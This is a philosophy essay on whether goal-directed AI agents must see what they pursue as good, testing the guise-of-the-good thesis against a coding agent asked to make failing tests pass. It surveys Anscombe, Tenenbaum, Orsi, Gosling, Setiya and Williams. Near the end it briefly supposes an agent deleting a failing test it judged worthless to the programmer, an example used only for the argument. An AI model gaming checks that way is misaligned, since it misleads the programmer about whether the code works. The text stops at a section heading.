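# Must goal-directed AI agents see what they choose as desirable?

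## The question and the ideas it rests on

The guise of the good is an old philosophical thesis that a person who wants something, or does something intentionally, sees some good in it. Philosophers developed the thesis with human beings in mind. Engineers now build artificial systems that pursue goals over many steps with little supervision, and it is an open question whether the thesis also holds for these systems.

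The question arises even in ordinary software work. Suppose several of a program's automated tests fail, and a programmer asks a language-model agent to make all the failing tests pass. Such an agent is a language model (a network trained to continue text) that is given tools and run in a loop so that it can carry out a task in many steps. The agent runs the tests, reads the error messages, opens the relevant files, changes a few lines and runs the tests again. Two still fail. It undoes one change, tries another, and continues until every test passes. Then it stops and reports that it has finished.

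Must the agent see anything good in getting all the tests to pass? If the programmer had done the work herself, most people would readily say that she saw something good in it, because it would give her a working program or let her go home on time. It is harder to say this of the agent. If asked why it changed a certain line, it will give a sensible answer, perhaps that users need reliable code. But a language model can give a sensible answer on almost any subject, so the answer alone is little evidence that anything seemed worthwhile to the agent while it edited.

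### The thesis and its history

Tenenbaum (2013), in the encyclopedia entry *Guise of the Good*, gives the usual formulation: whatever an agent desires or pursues, the agent in some way thinks good. Francesco Orsi's survey article *The Guise of the Good* illustrates the idea's appeal with an everyday example. He stops writing, walks to the medicine cabinet and puts drops in his eyes. A brain scientist could trace the causes of these movements, and someone else could mention that his doctor had told him to use the drops. But the episode is intelligible as something he did because his eyes felt tired and using the drops seemed to him a good idea. This explanation holds even if he made a mistake. He may have picked up an irritating solution by accident, or chosen a strong antibiotic and preferred to ignore its side effects, but he still saw a point in using the drops.

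Orsi lists what defenders of the thesis normally agree on, and two of these points determine how it applies to machines. First, "good" is an evaluative word, so seeing something as good means seeing it as worth doing. An agent that merely registers that its instructions call for passing tests does not yet see passing tests as good. Second, defenders take themselves to be describing what desire or intentional action is, much as a chemist does who identifies water with H2O. If they are right, the thesis applies to anything that desires or acts, whatever it is made of. Orsi also describes a weaker version, taken from the philosopher Kieran Setiya, on which it is a fact of natural history that human beings tend to act for reasons they regard as good. This version implies nothing about a coding agent, because it only describes a human tendency.

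The thesis goes back to Plato's early dialogues and Socrates' idea that nobody willingly acts badly. Aristotle held that the object of desire is the good or the apparent good, Thomas Aquinas developed this into an account of the will in the thirteenth century, and Kant knew it as "the old formula of the Schools". Margot Must, presenting Orsi's book *The Guise of the Good: A Philosophical History* (2023) for the University of Tartu, lists as doubters William of Ockham, who had theological reasons, then Hobbes and Spinoza, and Nietzsche, who rejected the thesis outright. According to the publisher's summary of the book, the thesis was then relatively neglected until Elizabeth Anscombe published *Intention* in 1957. She argued that wanting a thing makes sense only if one can say what is desirable about it, though scholars dispute whether she held the thesis in exactly Orsi's form. Donald Davidson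 defended a related view of action in 1963. Michael Stocker in 1979 and David Velleman in 1992 made influential attacks on the thesis, but since about 2000 it has again found many defenders.

### Versions of the thesis

Philosophers apply the thesis to desire, to intentional action, or to both. In the version about desire, an agent desires something only if it appears good to the agent in some respect. In the version about intentional action, an agent does something intentionally only if the agent sees some good in doing it. An intentional action is something an agent does for a reason, unlike a sneeze. If intentional action always requires a matching desire, the version about action follows from the version about desire. Orsi reports that Joseph Raz defends the thesis for intentions but not for desires, Jennifer Hawkins defends it for desires and leaves action aside, and Tenenbaum defends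 it for both. Someone might well accept that the coding agent edited the file for a reason but not that it desired anything, in which case only the version about action applies to it.

Defenders also disagree about what seeing good in something is. Raz thinks it is a belief. Tenenbaum thinks it is an appearance of value, a state in which something seems good to an agent, whether or not it is good and whether or not the agent believes it is. For example, a smoker may be convinced that there is no reason at all to have the next cigarette, yet it may still seem worth having to him.

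A stronger, comparative version matches degrees of wanting to degrees of judged value: what the agent wants more, the agent judges better. It is easy to confuse with a principle of Davidson's that runs in the opposite direction. Write B(x, y) for "the agent judges x better than y" and W(x, y) for "the agent wants x more than y". Then the two are

Davidson's principle: B(x, y) → W(x, y)

Comparative guise of the good: W(x, y) → B(x, y)

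Under Davidson's principle, an agent who judges y better than x also wants y more, so it never wants x more while judging y better. As Tenenbaum notes, however, such an agent may want x more while judging the two equally good, or while having no view about which is better. His example is a donor who thinks a gift to Oxfam is just as good as one to the American Heart Association but still prefers to give to the heart charity. Davidson's principle allows this preference, but the comparative guise of the good rules it out. The coding agent might have two ways to repair a failing test and always choose the shorter one. If that choice shows what it wants more, the comparative version implies that it judges the shorter repair better. Some defenders go further and hold that every evaluative judgment motivates.

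Hobbes's version of the thesis is trivially true. In the chapter of *Leviathan* (1651) entitled *Of the Interior Beginnings of Voluntary Motions*, he describes desire as a small beginning of motion toward something, and "good" as the name each man gives to whatever he desires. Whatever anyone desires is then good by his own lights, by definition. In the same way, passing tests are good for a coding agent once we agree that it is heading toward them, and a clean floor is good for a vacuum cleaner. Tenenbaum objects that this runs contrary to the whole motivation of the thesis. Its defenders want goodness to guide desire, much as truth guides belief, and goodness can't do that if it is only a label for what is already desired. On Hobbes's version, an AI agent must see good in what it pursues, but only because of how "good" is defined, so we learn nothing about the agent.

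### What the thesis does not claim

Apart from Hobbes's version, none of these requires a view about what is good in fact. Aquinas wrote in his *Summa Theologiae*, in the question on *The Objects of the Will*, that a thing need not be good in reality for the will to tend toward it, but the person has to apprehend it as good. Real goodness is not sufficient either. Orsi points out that someone who wants a thing that happens to be beneficial, but pays no regard to the benefit, does not yet want it under the guise of the good. So it does not matter here whether the programmer's tests were well written or whether their passing did anyone any good.

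In the guise of the good, "good" covers more than moral good. A man who sees his enemy's ruin as good satisfies the thesis, and so does a man who sees only his own pleasure as good. Defenders of the thesis do not claim that everyone ultimately pursues pleasure, or any other single thing. Tenenbaum carefully distinguishes the thesis from motivational internalism, which is roughly the view that anyone who judges an act to be morally right is motivated to do it. Philosophers often cite psychopaths and amoralists as counterexamples to internalism. They are not counterexamples to the guise of the good, because they may pursue what they consider good without pursuing anything they consider morally good.

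Likewise, a machine that prints moral principles and then acts against them is not a counterexample to the thesis, and proving that the thesis covers every artificial agent would not show that any of them is benevolent. The thesis may or may not narrow the range of possible goals at all. That question bears on the orthogonality thesis from *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012), which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal (a goal pursued for itself).

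### Goals and agency

So far the coding agent has counted as pursuing a goal without any account of what that takes. In a thin sense, a system is goal-directed if it adjusts its behaviour across changing circumstances so that a certain result comes about. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper that they updated in July 2026, give a fuller account. Joyce Chai is a computer scientist and Peter Railton a philosopher, and they treat agency as something that systems have to different degrees along several dimensions. They start from seven capacities:

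1. Representation: detecting and representing the environment, the system's own state and the behaviours open to it.
2. Goal-directedness: having or acquiring goals, or a value function, and directing internal resources such as energy toward them.
3. Expectation: using representations and goals together to assign expected values to the available behaviours.
4. Decision-making: selecting and starting a behaviour on the basis of its expected value or some other criterion.
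5. Planning and self-monitoring: forming and carrying out sequences of actions over time.
6. Learning: detecting when a result departs from expectation, and revising the expectation.
7. Autonomy: exercising the other six more or less without outside control.

A system's agential profile is the extent to which it has each capacity. A "smart" robotic vacuum cleaner has a low agential profile, but Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that it has some claim to being an agent. It learns a map of the room by wandering about, checks the dust level from time to time and turns itself on or off accordingly. Draughts might blow a speck of dust along the same path, but only the cleaner uses information to accomplish a task.

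AlphaZero, the game-playing program from Google DeepMind, has much more capacity to learn. It reached championship level at chess and Go by playing against itself, building a complex evaluative model of each game that allowed it to make entirely new moves. Its developers argued that it played better as they removed more human input.

The word "evaluative" can mislead here, because engineers use "value function" for a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation or an action. Reward is the number that a training process gives for a piece of behaviour and uses to change the system. A chess position can have a high value in that sense, but whether it seems good to AlphaZero is still an open question. The list of seven capacities does not settle that question, because Chai and Railton put "affect and evaluation" among the additional capacities of more sophisticated agents,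 together with self-reflection and self-regulation in light of norms. A system could have all seven, and be an agent by their account, while philosophers still disagreed about whether it ever regards anything as worth doing.

The coding agent has a good share of the seven, since it plans, monitors its progress and revises its edits when the tests fail. Its goal came from the programmer, which is typical. Chai and Railton observe that people still specify most of the goals of current AI systems and leave the systems to form the sub-goals and carry out the plans. The thesis still applies to an agent whose goal came from someone else. An employee's tasks also come from someone else, and a defender of the thesis would still expect the employee to see some point in doing them, even if it is only the pay.

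### Three readings of "the agent pursues a goal"

People can agree on everything the coding agent does and still mean different things when they say that it pursues a goal.

On a predictive reading, they mean that ascribing the goal is a useful way to predict what the agent will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this the intentional stance. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, apply the idea to AI governance and call something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals. Such a description is rarely useful for a rock but often useful for a walking robot, though it stops being useful when the owner sends the robot for scrap. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, defines a minimal kind of goal-directedness along the same lines, and adds that the patterns of behaviour that make the stance work are objective. A chess program qualifies because ascribing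 to it the goal of capturing the queen sometimes helps us understand its play, whereas a pocket calculator doesn't qualify because there is no state it keeps seeking out.

The coding agent easily meets this test, since anyone who knows its goal can predict that a failed edit will lead to another edit. On the predictive reading, it need not see any good in getting the code to pass its tests. The prediction requires no inner appearance of value, and adding one wouldn't improve it. Orsi mentions that some philosophers treat the thesis as a principle of charity, on which we make sense of others by supposing that they see something good in what they do. An interpreter could apply that principle to the coding agent, but that would do little to show that the agent sees anything as good. The thesis would be true of the agent almost as trivially as it is under Hobbes's definition.

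On a functional reading, to say that the agent pursues a goal is to describe how it works inside. Dung draws a line between goal-directed and habitual control of behaviour. Under goal-directed control, a system represents the value of outcomes separately from its information about which actions lead to which outcomes. It combines the two into an expected value for each action a,

EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) × V(o),

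where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P(o | a) is the probability of o given a, and V(o) is the value of o. It then selects the action with the highest total. Under habitual control, the system has learned values for the actions themselves, and it does not represent the outcomes that made those actions worth taking. Both kinds of control could produce the same edits. They come apart when an outcome loses its value. Suppose the programmer abandons the project halfway through. A system under goal-directed control can lower V for "all tests pass" and stop editing at once, whereas a purely habitual system has to learn afresh which actions pay.

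Here the question about the good becomes an empirical one about whether anything in the agent ranks outcomes and moves it to act, as an appearance of value does in a person. The answer may well differ between designs, and an agent's behaviour in a single run often won't reveal it. A sceptic can also accept that a system ranks outcomes but deny that this makes any of them seem good to it. Inspecting the system would not settle that disagreement, because it is philosophical.

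On a mental reading, the agent really wants the tests to pass, or intends to make them pass, as the programmer might. Patrick Butlin has argued that some existing systems come close to this. He argues that systems that learn from reward and model the outcomes of their actions represent facts that count in favour of those actions, given their goals, and so act for reasons. Dung replies that this amounts only to goal-directed control. He proposes that it is enough for intentional agency if a system has beliefs of its own, can combine them flexibly with one another and with different motives, adjusts them to new evidence, and can reflect on reasons as reasons and endorse or revise them. He leaves open whether these conditions are necessary, and he does not include consciousness among them.

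The thesis has its full force only on the mental reading, and even then it yields a conditional. If the coding agent really wants the tests to pass, or intentionally makes them pass, then something about their passing must appear good to it. Suppose that nothing does. A critic will conclude that the thesis is false, since the agent acts with no good in view. A defender will conclude instead that the agent wanted nothing and did nothing intentionally, however purposeful the editing looked. The defender has a precedent in Aquinas, who distinguished the natural appetite of a thing, which follows from its form without its apprehending anything, from the appetite of animals and people, which follows from something they apprehend. He was writing about natural things, not software, but his distinction leaves room for a system that tends toward a result and sees nothing in it. The example of the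 coding agent cannot settle the dispute by itself, because each side can describe all the edits in its own terms. The defender needs a reason, independent of any view about machines, for thinking that wanting and acting require an appearance of good.

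## The argument that an action makes sense only if some good is seen in it

Anscombe (1957) gives one reason of this kind in *Intention*, a book that shaped the modern philosophy of action. She starts from the everyday question "Why are you doing that?" and works out what sort of answer it calls for. She brings in goodness only near the end, when she asks where the answers can stop. Nearly all her examples are of people, but no step of the argument depends on human biology, so we can try applying it to the coding agent.

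### The question "Why?" and the series of answers

Anscombe defines intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies in a special sense, the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. She explains that sense largely by describing replies that reject the question. Singh, in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, sets out three circumstances in which this happens:

- The person did not know she was doing it. Singh imagines spraying a lawn with what he takes to be weed killer, when it is in fact grass killer. He is spraying the lawn intentionally, but he is not spraying grass killer on it intentionally. One action can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another.
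- The movement was involuntary, like the jerk the body sometimes gives on falling asleep.
- The reply gives evidence or a cause. "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" explains what happened but gives no reason for doing it.

Anscombe holds that answering "for no particular reason" does not reject the question "Why?", just as answering "None" does not reject the question of how much money you have in your pocket. So a person can act intentionally without a reason. But she argues that this can't be the usual case, because if people only ever gave that reply, the question "Why?" would not exist in the relevant sense, and neither would intentional action.

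More often one answer leads to another. In her best-known example, a man is moving his arm up and down because he is working a pump. He is working the pump to fill the water supply of a house, and he is doing that because the water contains poison and he means to kill the people inside. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, compares these descriptions to Russian dolls, since each describes the same activity in a wider setting. The people inside belong to a government, so by poisoning them the man is also bringing about a change of regime. He hopes a utopia will follow, but he has no idea how it would come about, so Millgram counts the utopia as something the man hopes for and not as part of what he is doing.

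The man must believe that each step in the series serves the next. He can't be pumping in order to fill the tank if he admits that pumping won't fill it. But he doesn't have to recite the series to himself while he pumps. Anscombe says that she is describing an order in the action, not what goes on in the agent's mind. A series like this could therefore describe a machine's behaviour whether or not the machine produced any text about its reasons.

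If a man wants something, we can ask him what he wants it for, or in what respect it is desirable. The series ends when he gives what Anscombe calls a desirability characterization, an answer that shows what is good about the thing wanted, so that asking "what for?" again has no point. Gosling, in *Desirability Characterisations*, gives the example of a farmer going to market to buy a Jersey cow, which he wants because any farm like his could do with one. We may not know why a farm like his could do with a Jersey cow, but it would be silly to ask what he wants with a thing he could do with.

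In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. An action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it in the special sense.
2. Apart from occasional acts done for no particular reason, the answers form a series, in which each says what the one before was for.
3. The series has to stop at something the agent wants without wanting it for anything further.
4. To want something in this way, the agent must see it as desirable in some respect.
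5. So anyone who acts for a reason sees some good in what she is ultimately after.

Anscombe holds that the good takes many forms, none of which anyone is compelled to want, and she criticizes the Aristotelian proof that all of a man's actions have one final end. A desirability characterization need not be decent. One of her examples is "It befits a Nazi to spend his last hour exterminating Jews". That answer ends the "what for?" questions, though it can still be attacked in other ways.

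She does restrict what can count as an answer, as Bond (1981) explains in *On Desiring the Desirable*. The agent may be wrong that the thing has the good feature, but the feature must really be a form of good. Someone might take a useless tonic because he thinks it is healthy. He is wrong about the tonic, but we can understand what he wants because health is a real form of good. We would not understand him if he wanted the tonic because its name had seven letters and could say nothing more about why that mattered.

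### A saucer of mud and a man who turns on radios

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, which Anscombe supports with an example. Suppose a man says he wants a saucer of mud. Someone asks what for, and he says it isn't for anything, he just wants it. The questioner will naturally try to find out what he sees in it. If he replies that philosophers have shown that anything can be an object of desire, and that he happens to want this, Anscombe calls the reply "fair nonsense". She thinks we have no idea what it would be for him to want the mud, because he hasn't said what he sees in it, and that is what would make it a case of wanting.

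Tenenbaum objects to the example because a saucer of mud is neither an action nor a state of affairs, so it may not have the right form to be wanted at all. We can't believe a saucer of mud either, but that doesn't show that belief involves goodness. We can easily repair the example by having the man want to hold the mud, and other philosophers have given cases that avoid the problem. Raz, for example, describes someone who counts blades of grass and someone who drinks coffee for the love of Sophocles.

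Warren Quinn's 1993 example bears most directly on machines. He imagines a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he finds switched off. The man doesn't want to hear music or the news, and he doesn't mind silence. If wanting were only a disposition to bring something about, we would have to say that he wants the radios to be on, and that this gives him a reason to turn the next one on. Quinn thinks it gives him no such reason. Knowing about the disposition lets us predict what he'll do in a room full of radios, but it doesn't help us see any sense in his doing it.

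Training may similarly have left a coding agent disposed to make failing tests pass whenever someone asks. The agent is far more resourceful than Quinn's man, who only has to find a switch, but its resourcefulness concerns only how it reaches the goal. If its wanting the tests to pass consists only of this disposition, a follower of Quinn will say that it has no more reason to make them pass than the man has to turn on the radio.

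Raz reaches a similar result by starting from what a reason is. A reason for doing something is a consideration that counts in favour of doing it. To act *for* that reason, the agent must be moved by it as counting in favour of the action, which involves thinking that there is some good in the action. According to Orsi, in *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good*, even critics of the thesis agree that it is initially attractive because it explains acting for a reason as acting in the light of something that appears good.

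Tenenbaum lists Raz among the philosophers who responded to counterexamples by restricting the thesis to normal or otherwise privileged cases. On this restricted version, a person might sometimes act without seeing any good in the action, just as a person might sometimes act for no particular reason. This exception doesn't obviously cover the coding agent, because if the agent never sees any good in what it does, acting that way is normal for it.

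Tenenbaum concedes that the examples of the mud and the radios don't settle the issue. A critic can insist that these wants are odd but possible. Critics also have their own examples, such as Velleman's perverse agents, who want things because they are bad. The mud and the radios at least show that we find some wants baffling until we hear what the person sees in them, but it takes further argument to show that such wants are impossible.

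### The series for the failing tests

A programmer asks a coding agent why it changed a line. The agent says it was fixing the parser, the part of the program that breaks input into usable pieces. The programmer asks why it was fixing the parser, and it answers, "So that the tests pass." When the programmer asks why it is making the tests pass, it answers, "Because I was told to."

The first two answers fit Anscombe's pattern well. By changing the line the agent is fixing the parser, and by fixing the parser it is making the tests pass, much as the man fills the tank by working the pump. We can also check these answers without taking the agent's word for them. If a change makes no difference to the tests, the agent undoes it and tries something else. If it carried on rewriting the parser after finding that the failures came from another file, we would have grounds to doubt that it was doing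 so to make the tests pass. (Whether models report their reasons truly is a question for experiments.)

"Because I was told to" is a harder case, for people too. Anscombe uses "I put it down because he told me to" as an example where the line between a mental cause and a reason is not sharp. The coding agent's answer might mean at least three things.

Perhaps the agent sees something worthwhile in doing what the programmer asks. Singh points to Anscombe's condition on motives that look back to a past event, such as gratitude and revenge. The past event counts as a reason, and not just as a mental cause, if the person thinks of it as good or bad and of his own action as doing good or harm. By analogy, the programmer's request would give the agent a reason if the agent thought of carrying it out as doing her some good. "It will help her" would then be a desirability characterization, and asking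 what the good of helping her was would be as odd as asking the farmer his extra question. The agent may well say that it wanted to help, but it hasn't said so yet, and if we supply that answer ourselves, we are assuming what we wanted to find out.

The answer might instead report a cause, as "because I was startled" does. The request was part of the text the model received, and a model with its training responds to such text by editing files. A cause can start a flexible process as well as a simple one, so the answer could still report a cause even though the agent keeps looking for ways to make the tests pass, whereas a startled man whose first movement misses the cup doesn't look for another way to knock it over. The request might fix a target that then guides every edit, although there is nothing to say in favour of the target except that the request fixed it. The agent would then be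 like Quinn's man, though its task is much harder than turning on a radio.

Finally, the agent might in effect answer, "Ask the programmer what the tests are for." She could complete the series easily, since she wants a working program. It is then natural to treat the whole series as hers, with the agent's edits as part of how she is getting her code repaired. Anscombe herself discusses a man who directs a project without seeing it. But on this reading the good that makes sense of the edits appears to the programmer, and we have still found none that appears to the agent. An employee who says "ask my boss" can usually still tell us why *he* is doing the work. If the coding agent cannot say why it is making the edits, its own part of the series ends in a goal with nothing said in its favour.

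Only the first reading gives the agent the sort of ending Anscombe requires. The three readings agree about all the edits and about the first two answers, so we can't choose between them by watching the agent work through the tests.

### Can the series end in a bare goal?

The agent's series might still be acceptable if a series can properly end in something other than a good. Gosling argues that the case against this is much weaker than it seems.

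He begins with the idea that a desirability characterization stops further questions. A man shops for lobster because he enjoys his food. A friend persuades him that only healthy food is really enjoyable, so he asks for a nut cutlet instead. Asked why he wants it, he says "It's healthy," but he wants healthy food only for the pleasure of it. Anyone who stopped asking there would mistake a pleasure-seeker for a hypochondriac. We normally don't ask why someone wants healthy food because the want is familiar, but the question still makes sense.

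Breakfast is a similarly familiar goal. Gosling imagines wandering round a small town on holiday, looking for a restaurant because he wants breakfast. He has never asked himself what he wants breakfast for. On reflection, he might say that it is enjoyable or that it keeps one going through the morning, but he would only just have thought of these justifications, and they aren't why he set out. He was reasoning, since he looked for a restaurant as a means to breakfast, but his reasoning started from breakfast, which is simply what one has in the morning.

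Anscombe's defender could say that "breakfast" is itself a desirability characterization. In that case it will be hard to exclude lunch and tea, and before long any goal will qualify. Alternatively, the defender could say that the tourist's reasoning is defective. Gosling finds this more plausible but wants to know what the defect is. He suspects that we run together several things we might be asking with "What do you want that for?" and he separates them with a chess player who moves his knight:

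- We might want to know his purpose, which was to threaten the queen.
- We might want to know how well he thought it out. A beginner who can't fit the threat into any strategy shows that he hasn't reasoned enough.
- We might want to know what attracts him. Perhaps he has a romantic streak and gets a thrill from seeing a knight leap over a castle.

Answers such as "it's fun" or "it's thrilling" do end the question about attraction, since it would be odd to ask a player what he wants the fun for. But they don't answer the other two questions, and a player can have a good purpose and a sound strategy without finding any particular attraction in the move. Gosling concludes that desirability characterizations end questioning in this way only when we are asking about attraction, and that Anscombe needs a further argument to connect attraction with acting for a reason.

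Gosling then asks whether a whole population could do without attraction. He imagines one whose members aim to preserve life and extend knowledge, and put knowledge first when the two conflict. They justify nearly everything else by these two goals, and they plan and argue about means as we do, but they have no language of attraction and revulsion. If someone asks what they want life and knowledge for, they understand the question only as a request for a further purpose, and there isn't one. Gosling admits that they are a "rather chilling population" and that one is tempted to call them just machines. "But that is just abuse", he adds, and he sees no evident reason why intelligent beings could not have goals that they simply accept as goals.

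This is a strong case that an agent can act on a bare goal, but it is less clear that the population sees no good in its goals. Earlier in the paper, Gosling describes a man for whom breakfast is a considered priority, pursued for its own sake, and says that this man thinks breakfast is good. The population has surely given life and knowledge a considered priority too. A defender of the guise of the good could accept the story and say that giving something a considered priority is one way of seeing it as good, whether or not the agent feels any thrill. Gosling would reply that this is a thin sense of "good", in which pursuing something already counts as considering it good.

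The coding agent is in a weaker position than the population or the man devoted to breakfast. It took its goal from a message and will take a different one from the next message. Nothing in the three answers suggests that it gives passing tests a considered priority or finds them attractive.

### Acting because of something one thinks is no reason

Kieran Setiya accepts a good deal of Anscombe's account. He agrees that an agent who acts intentionally has an answer to the question "Why?". In Tenenbaum's example, someone asks why you shot the sheriff. "Because I wanted to avoid arrest" is the right sort of answer, and "because the pressure I put on the trigger was enough to release the bullet" isn't. Setiya denies that the right sort of answer has to present anything as good. His argument starts from two statements about an agent A who is doing φ:

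(1) A is φ-ing because p.

(2) p neither makes φ-ing good in any way nor gives A any reason to believe that it is.

(1) and (2) can both be true, since everyone agrees that people often act for bad reasons, and so the consideration that moves someone may not count in favor of the action at all. Setiya asks why A couldn't then believe both (1) and (2) about himself. He would know why he was acting and also believe that this gave him no reason to think there was any good in it. He would then be acting intentionally without having to see p as showing anything good about what he was doing.

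Tenenbaum's reply uses Moore's paradox. The sentence "It is raining and I don't believe that it is raining" could be true of me, since it often rains without my noticing. Yet I can't sensibly believe it, because if I believe that it is raining, I can't sensibly add that I don't. So two statements can be compatible even if the person they are about can't believe both, especially when one of them concerns that person's own state of mind. Setiya's (1) and (2) may be like this.

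The reply shows a gap in Setiya's argument, but it does not show that the two beliefs cannot be combined. In the case of rain, the trouble arises because the second half of the sentence denies the belief that the first half expresses. (1) and (2) clash in a similar way only if someone who says "I am doing this because p" is thereby treating p as counting in favour of doing it. Raz thinks the speaker is treating p this way and Setiya doesn't, which is the disagreement we started with.

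Setiya's argument concerns what an agent can believe about its own action, and a sentence the coding agent prints on request is little evidence of that. A programmer could easily get it to print "I am editing this file because I was told to, and that gives me no reason to think there is any good in it," but this wouldn't be a decisive example. The same model could also print Moore's sentence about the rain, and we wouldn't conclude that it believed it.

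### Williams's extra step

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams raises a different objection to the guise of the good. He thinks that going from wanting something to thinking it good takes "an extra step". Orsi finds three arguments for this in one short passage.

The first concerns personal ends. Williams suggests that calling something good means taking a point of view from which more than one person could recognize it as good. We pursue many of our ends without making any such claim on others. A man may be devoted to his football team without thinking that anyone else ought to see the value of its winning.

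Perhaps he need only think its winning would be good *for him*. Williams replies that what is good for a person has to do with their longer-term interests, and people often just want something now, with no thought of how it will affect their lives.

The remaining argument against the guise of the good is that someone who puts all the value in her life into satisfying one desire could surely still have others. The guise of the good rules this out, because on that view any other desire would also involve seeing value in its object. Orsi's example is a person who puts all value into a celibate spiritual life and still wants sex.

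Orsi rejects the natural reply that Williams has confused seeing something as good with judging it to be good. According to this reply, the celibate judges that only the spiritual life is worth having, but sex may still *appear* good to her, just as two equal lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after one has measured them. Orsi objects that if an appearance of good is a real evaluation, then the celibate has two conflicting evaluations and hasn't put all value into one desire. Orsi also thinks the difficulty about personal and immediate ends lies in the word "good", so switching from judgments to appearances doesn't remove it.

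Defenders could propose a kind of goodness that suits these ends, such as being good-here-and-now, but Orsi suspects that philosophers would be inventing it just to save the thesis. They could also say that the agent sees the thing as valuable *to her*, simply because she finds it valuable. This fails because, if we ask what is good about the thing, the answer "I find it good" doesn't tell us what she finds good in it.

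Orsi doesn't regard any of this as a refutation. He treats the arguments from personal and immediate ends as counterexamples that we might reasonably set aside if the guise of the good were the best overall account of action. He thinks the argument from one desire is harder to dismiss, though he grants that simply asserting that someone could desire something without seeing any value in it may beg the question. I think that concession matters a good deal for the celibate. If she is tempted, a defender can plausibly say that she does see some good in sex but reserves her considered approval for the spiritual life.

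Williams also remarks that a creature with only one desire might have no value in its life. The coding agent comes close to being such a creature during a single run, since if it wants anything, it wants the tests to pass. On the guise of the good, having that desire means it must see value in something. On Williams's view, it could have the purpose without taking the extra step of seeing value in it. Orsi mentions a looser version of the thesis, on which an agent must see good in some of its ends but not necessarily all. That version would allow for the celibate's unvalued desire but not for a machine with one purpose and no values, because the machine would have no other end to see good in.

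### Whether "good" means enough

So far "good" has covered pleasure, health, what befits someone and what would benefit a farm. Velleman and Peter Railton have both argued that such a broad notion creates a dilemma for the thesis, which Tenenbaum sets out. If we specify what the good is, for example pleasure or knowledge, the thesis implies that every intentional action aims at that thing, which is obviously false. If we instead define the good as whatever people aim at when they act, the thesis is true only by definition, as it was for Hobbes.

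Philip Clark replies with a middle position. He thinks the notion of a good life can be generic, in that anyone who reasons about what to do must aim at having one, without simply *meaning* "whatever such a person aims at". In his phrase, it has "a semantic life of its own". Tenenbaum similarly thinks that a formal notion of the good, one that doesn't say which things are good, can still constrain what counts as reasoning about action.

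The claim that belief aims at truth tells us something about believers without listing any truths. Showing someone that a belief is false gives him a reason to give it up, whatever the belief is about. Likewise, if action aims at the good, showing someone that there is no good in what she is doing should count against her doing it. Tenenbaum regards this as an advantage of the thesis, because it explains why we can criticize people for acting on bad reasons as we criticize them for believing things on poor evidence. Anscombe's version also avoids being trivial because it requires the good to be one of the real forms of good, so a person can't satisfy it merely by calling whatever he is after "good".

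These replies keep the thesis from being trivial, but they make it harder for a machine to satisfy. A robotic vacuum cleaner has a goal, but it would carry on even if clean floors were pointless. The coding agent is different, since the programmer can tell it that the tests check a feature nobody will ever use. If it then stops and asks whether she still wants the work done, it may seem to be responding to whether the task does any good. But it may only have learned to handle unclear instructions this way, in which case its behaviour still depends on what she wants and not on whether there is any good in passing the tests.

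### What the argument could show about machines

If the argument survives all of this, it would support the earlier conditional that if a system acts intentionally for a reason, it sees some good in what it is after. Someone sure that the coding agent acts this way can infer that it sees some good in passing the tests. But the conditional also allows someone sure that the agent sees no good in passing them to infer that it isn't acting intentionally for a reason.

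We rarely face this choice with human beings, because we already assume that they act for reasons. When a man says that he wants a saucer of mud, we look for the good he sees in it, and usually expect to find one, without wondering whether he is an agent. We don't know whether the coding agent acts intentionally or whether anything appears good to it, and we can't use a conditional to learn about one of these unless we already know about the other.

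On Anscombe's account, the agent acts for a reason only if its series ends in the right way, and we can't find that ending in the edits. The deadlock therefore remains even though the agent plans, corrects its mistakes, and the first links in its series hold up when we check them. We also can't rule the agent out because its answers are only words that it has learned to produce. Anscombe discusses intention in animals, which can't answer "Why?" at all, and she says that the term "intentional" relates to a form of description of events.

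To get any further, we would need evidence about one side of the conditional that doesn't depend on the other. We could look in the system's design and training for something that plays the part of an appearance of good. Or we could look for an account of intentional action that we can apply to the agent without first asking what good it sees in passing the tests.

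## Cases of wanting or acting with no good in view

Critics of the guise of the good have mostly attacked it with examples. If even one person clearly wants something while seeing no good in it, then wanting doesn't require an appearance of good, and the coding agent might want its tests to pass without seeing any good in that. Velleman complained in *The Guise of the Good* (1992) that the agent in much philosophy of action is "a square". Kirwin, in *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action* (2023), describes the critics as thinking that the thesis gives a neat and intuitive picture of human action, but that human action is often messier than that.

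### Wanting what one thinks worthless

Gary Watson imagined a losing squash player who feels an urge to smash his racket against his opponent. The player may see no value in hitting him. Watson also imagined an exhausted mother who is bathing a baby that won't stop crying and, for a moment, wants to drown it. The desire horrifies her, and even while she has it, she doesn't believe that drowning the baby would be good.

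These cases count heavily against the view that a desire is a belief that something is good. In *Desiring the Bad under the Guise of the Good*, Hawkins (2008) considers two ways of saving that view and rejects both. The first is to say that the mother in Watson's example believes both that drowning the baby would be good and that it would be bad. But then she would be contradicting herself, when in fact she is only tempted. The second is to say that she believes relief from the crying would be good but not worth drowning the baby for. But then her desire would be for relief, when in fact she wants to drown the baby.

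The main defence of the thesis is that what an agent wants need only appear good to him, even if he doesn't believe it is good. Hitting the opponent can look good to the squash player while he judges that nothing about it is good, just as the equal lines of the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them. This fits the experience of temptation, in which there is something to resist.

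Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker object to this defence in their chapter of *The Nature of Desire* (2017), edited by Lauria and Deonna. Philosophers introduced an appearance of good to explain how a desire can make sense of an action from the agent's point of view. Döring and Eker ask why an appearance the agent doesn't accept as true should do this any better than a desire with no evaluation in it. Hawkins would answer that the difference lies in how the desires feel. Acting on a bare urge feels mechanical and alien, whereas the object of an ordinary desire strikes us in a way that makes pursuing it feel natural.

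A coding agent might write in its notes that deleting a failing test would be worthless to the programmer, and then delete the test. Its behaviour would resemble the squash player's if he gave in to his urge to hit someone. But we take the player's low opinion of hitting people to be sincere, and most of us know such urges from our own experience. The agent's note may not express any opinion, and the deletion doesn't show that deleting the test looked good to it.

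### Wanting something because it is bad

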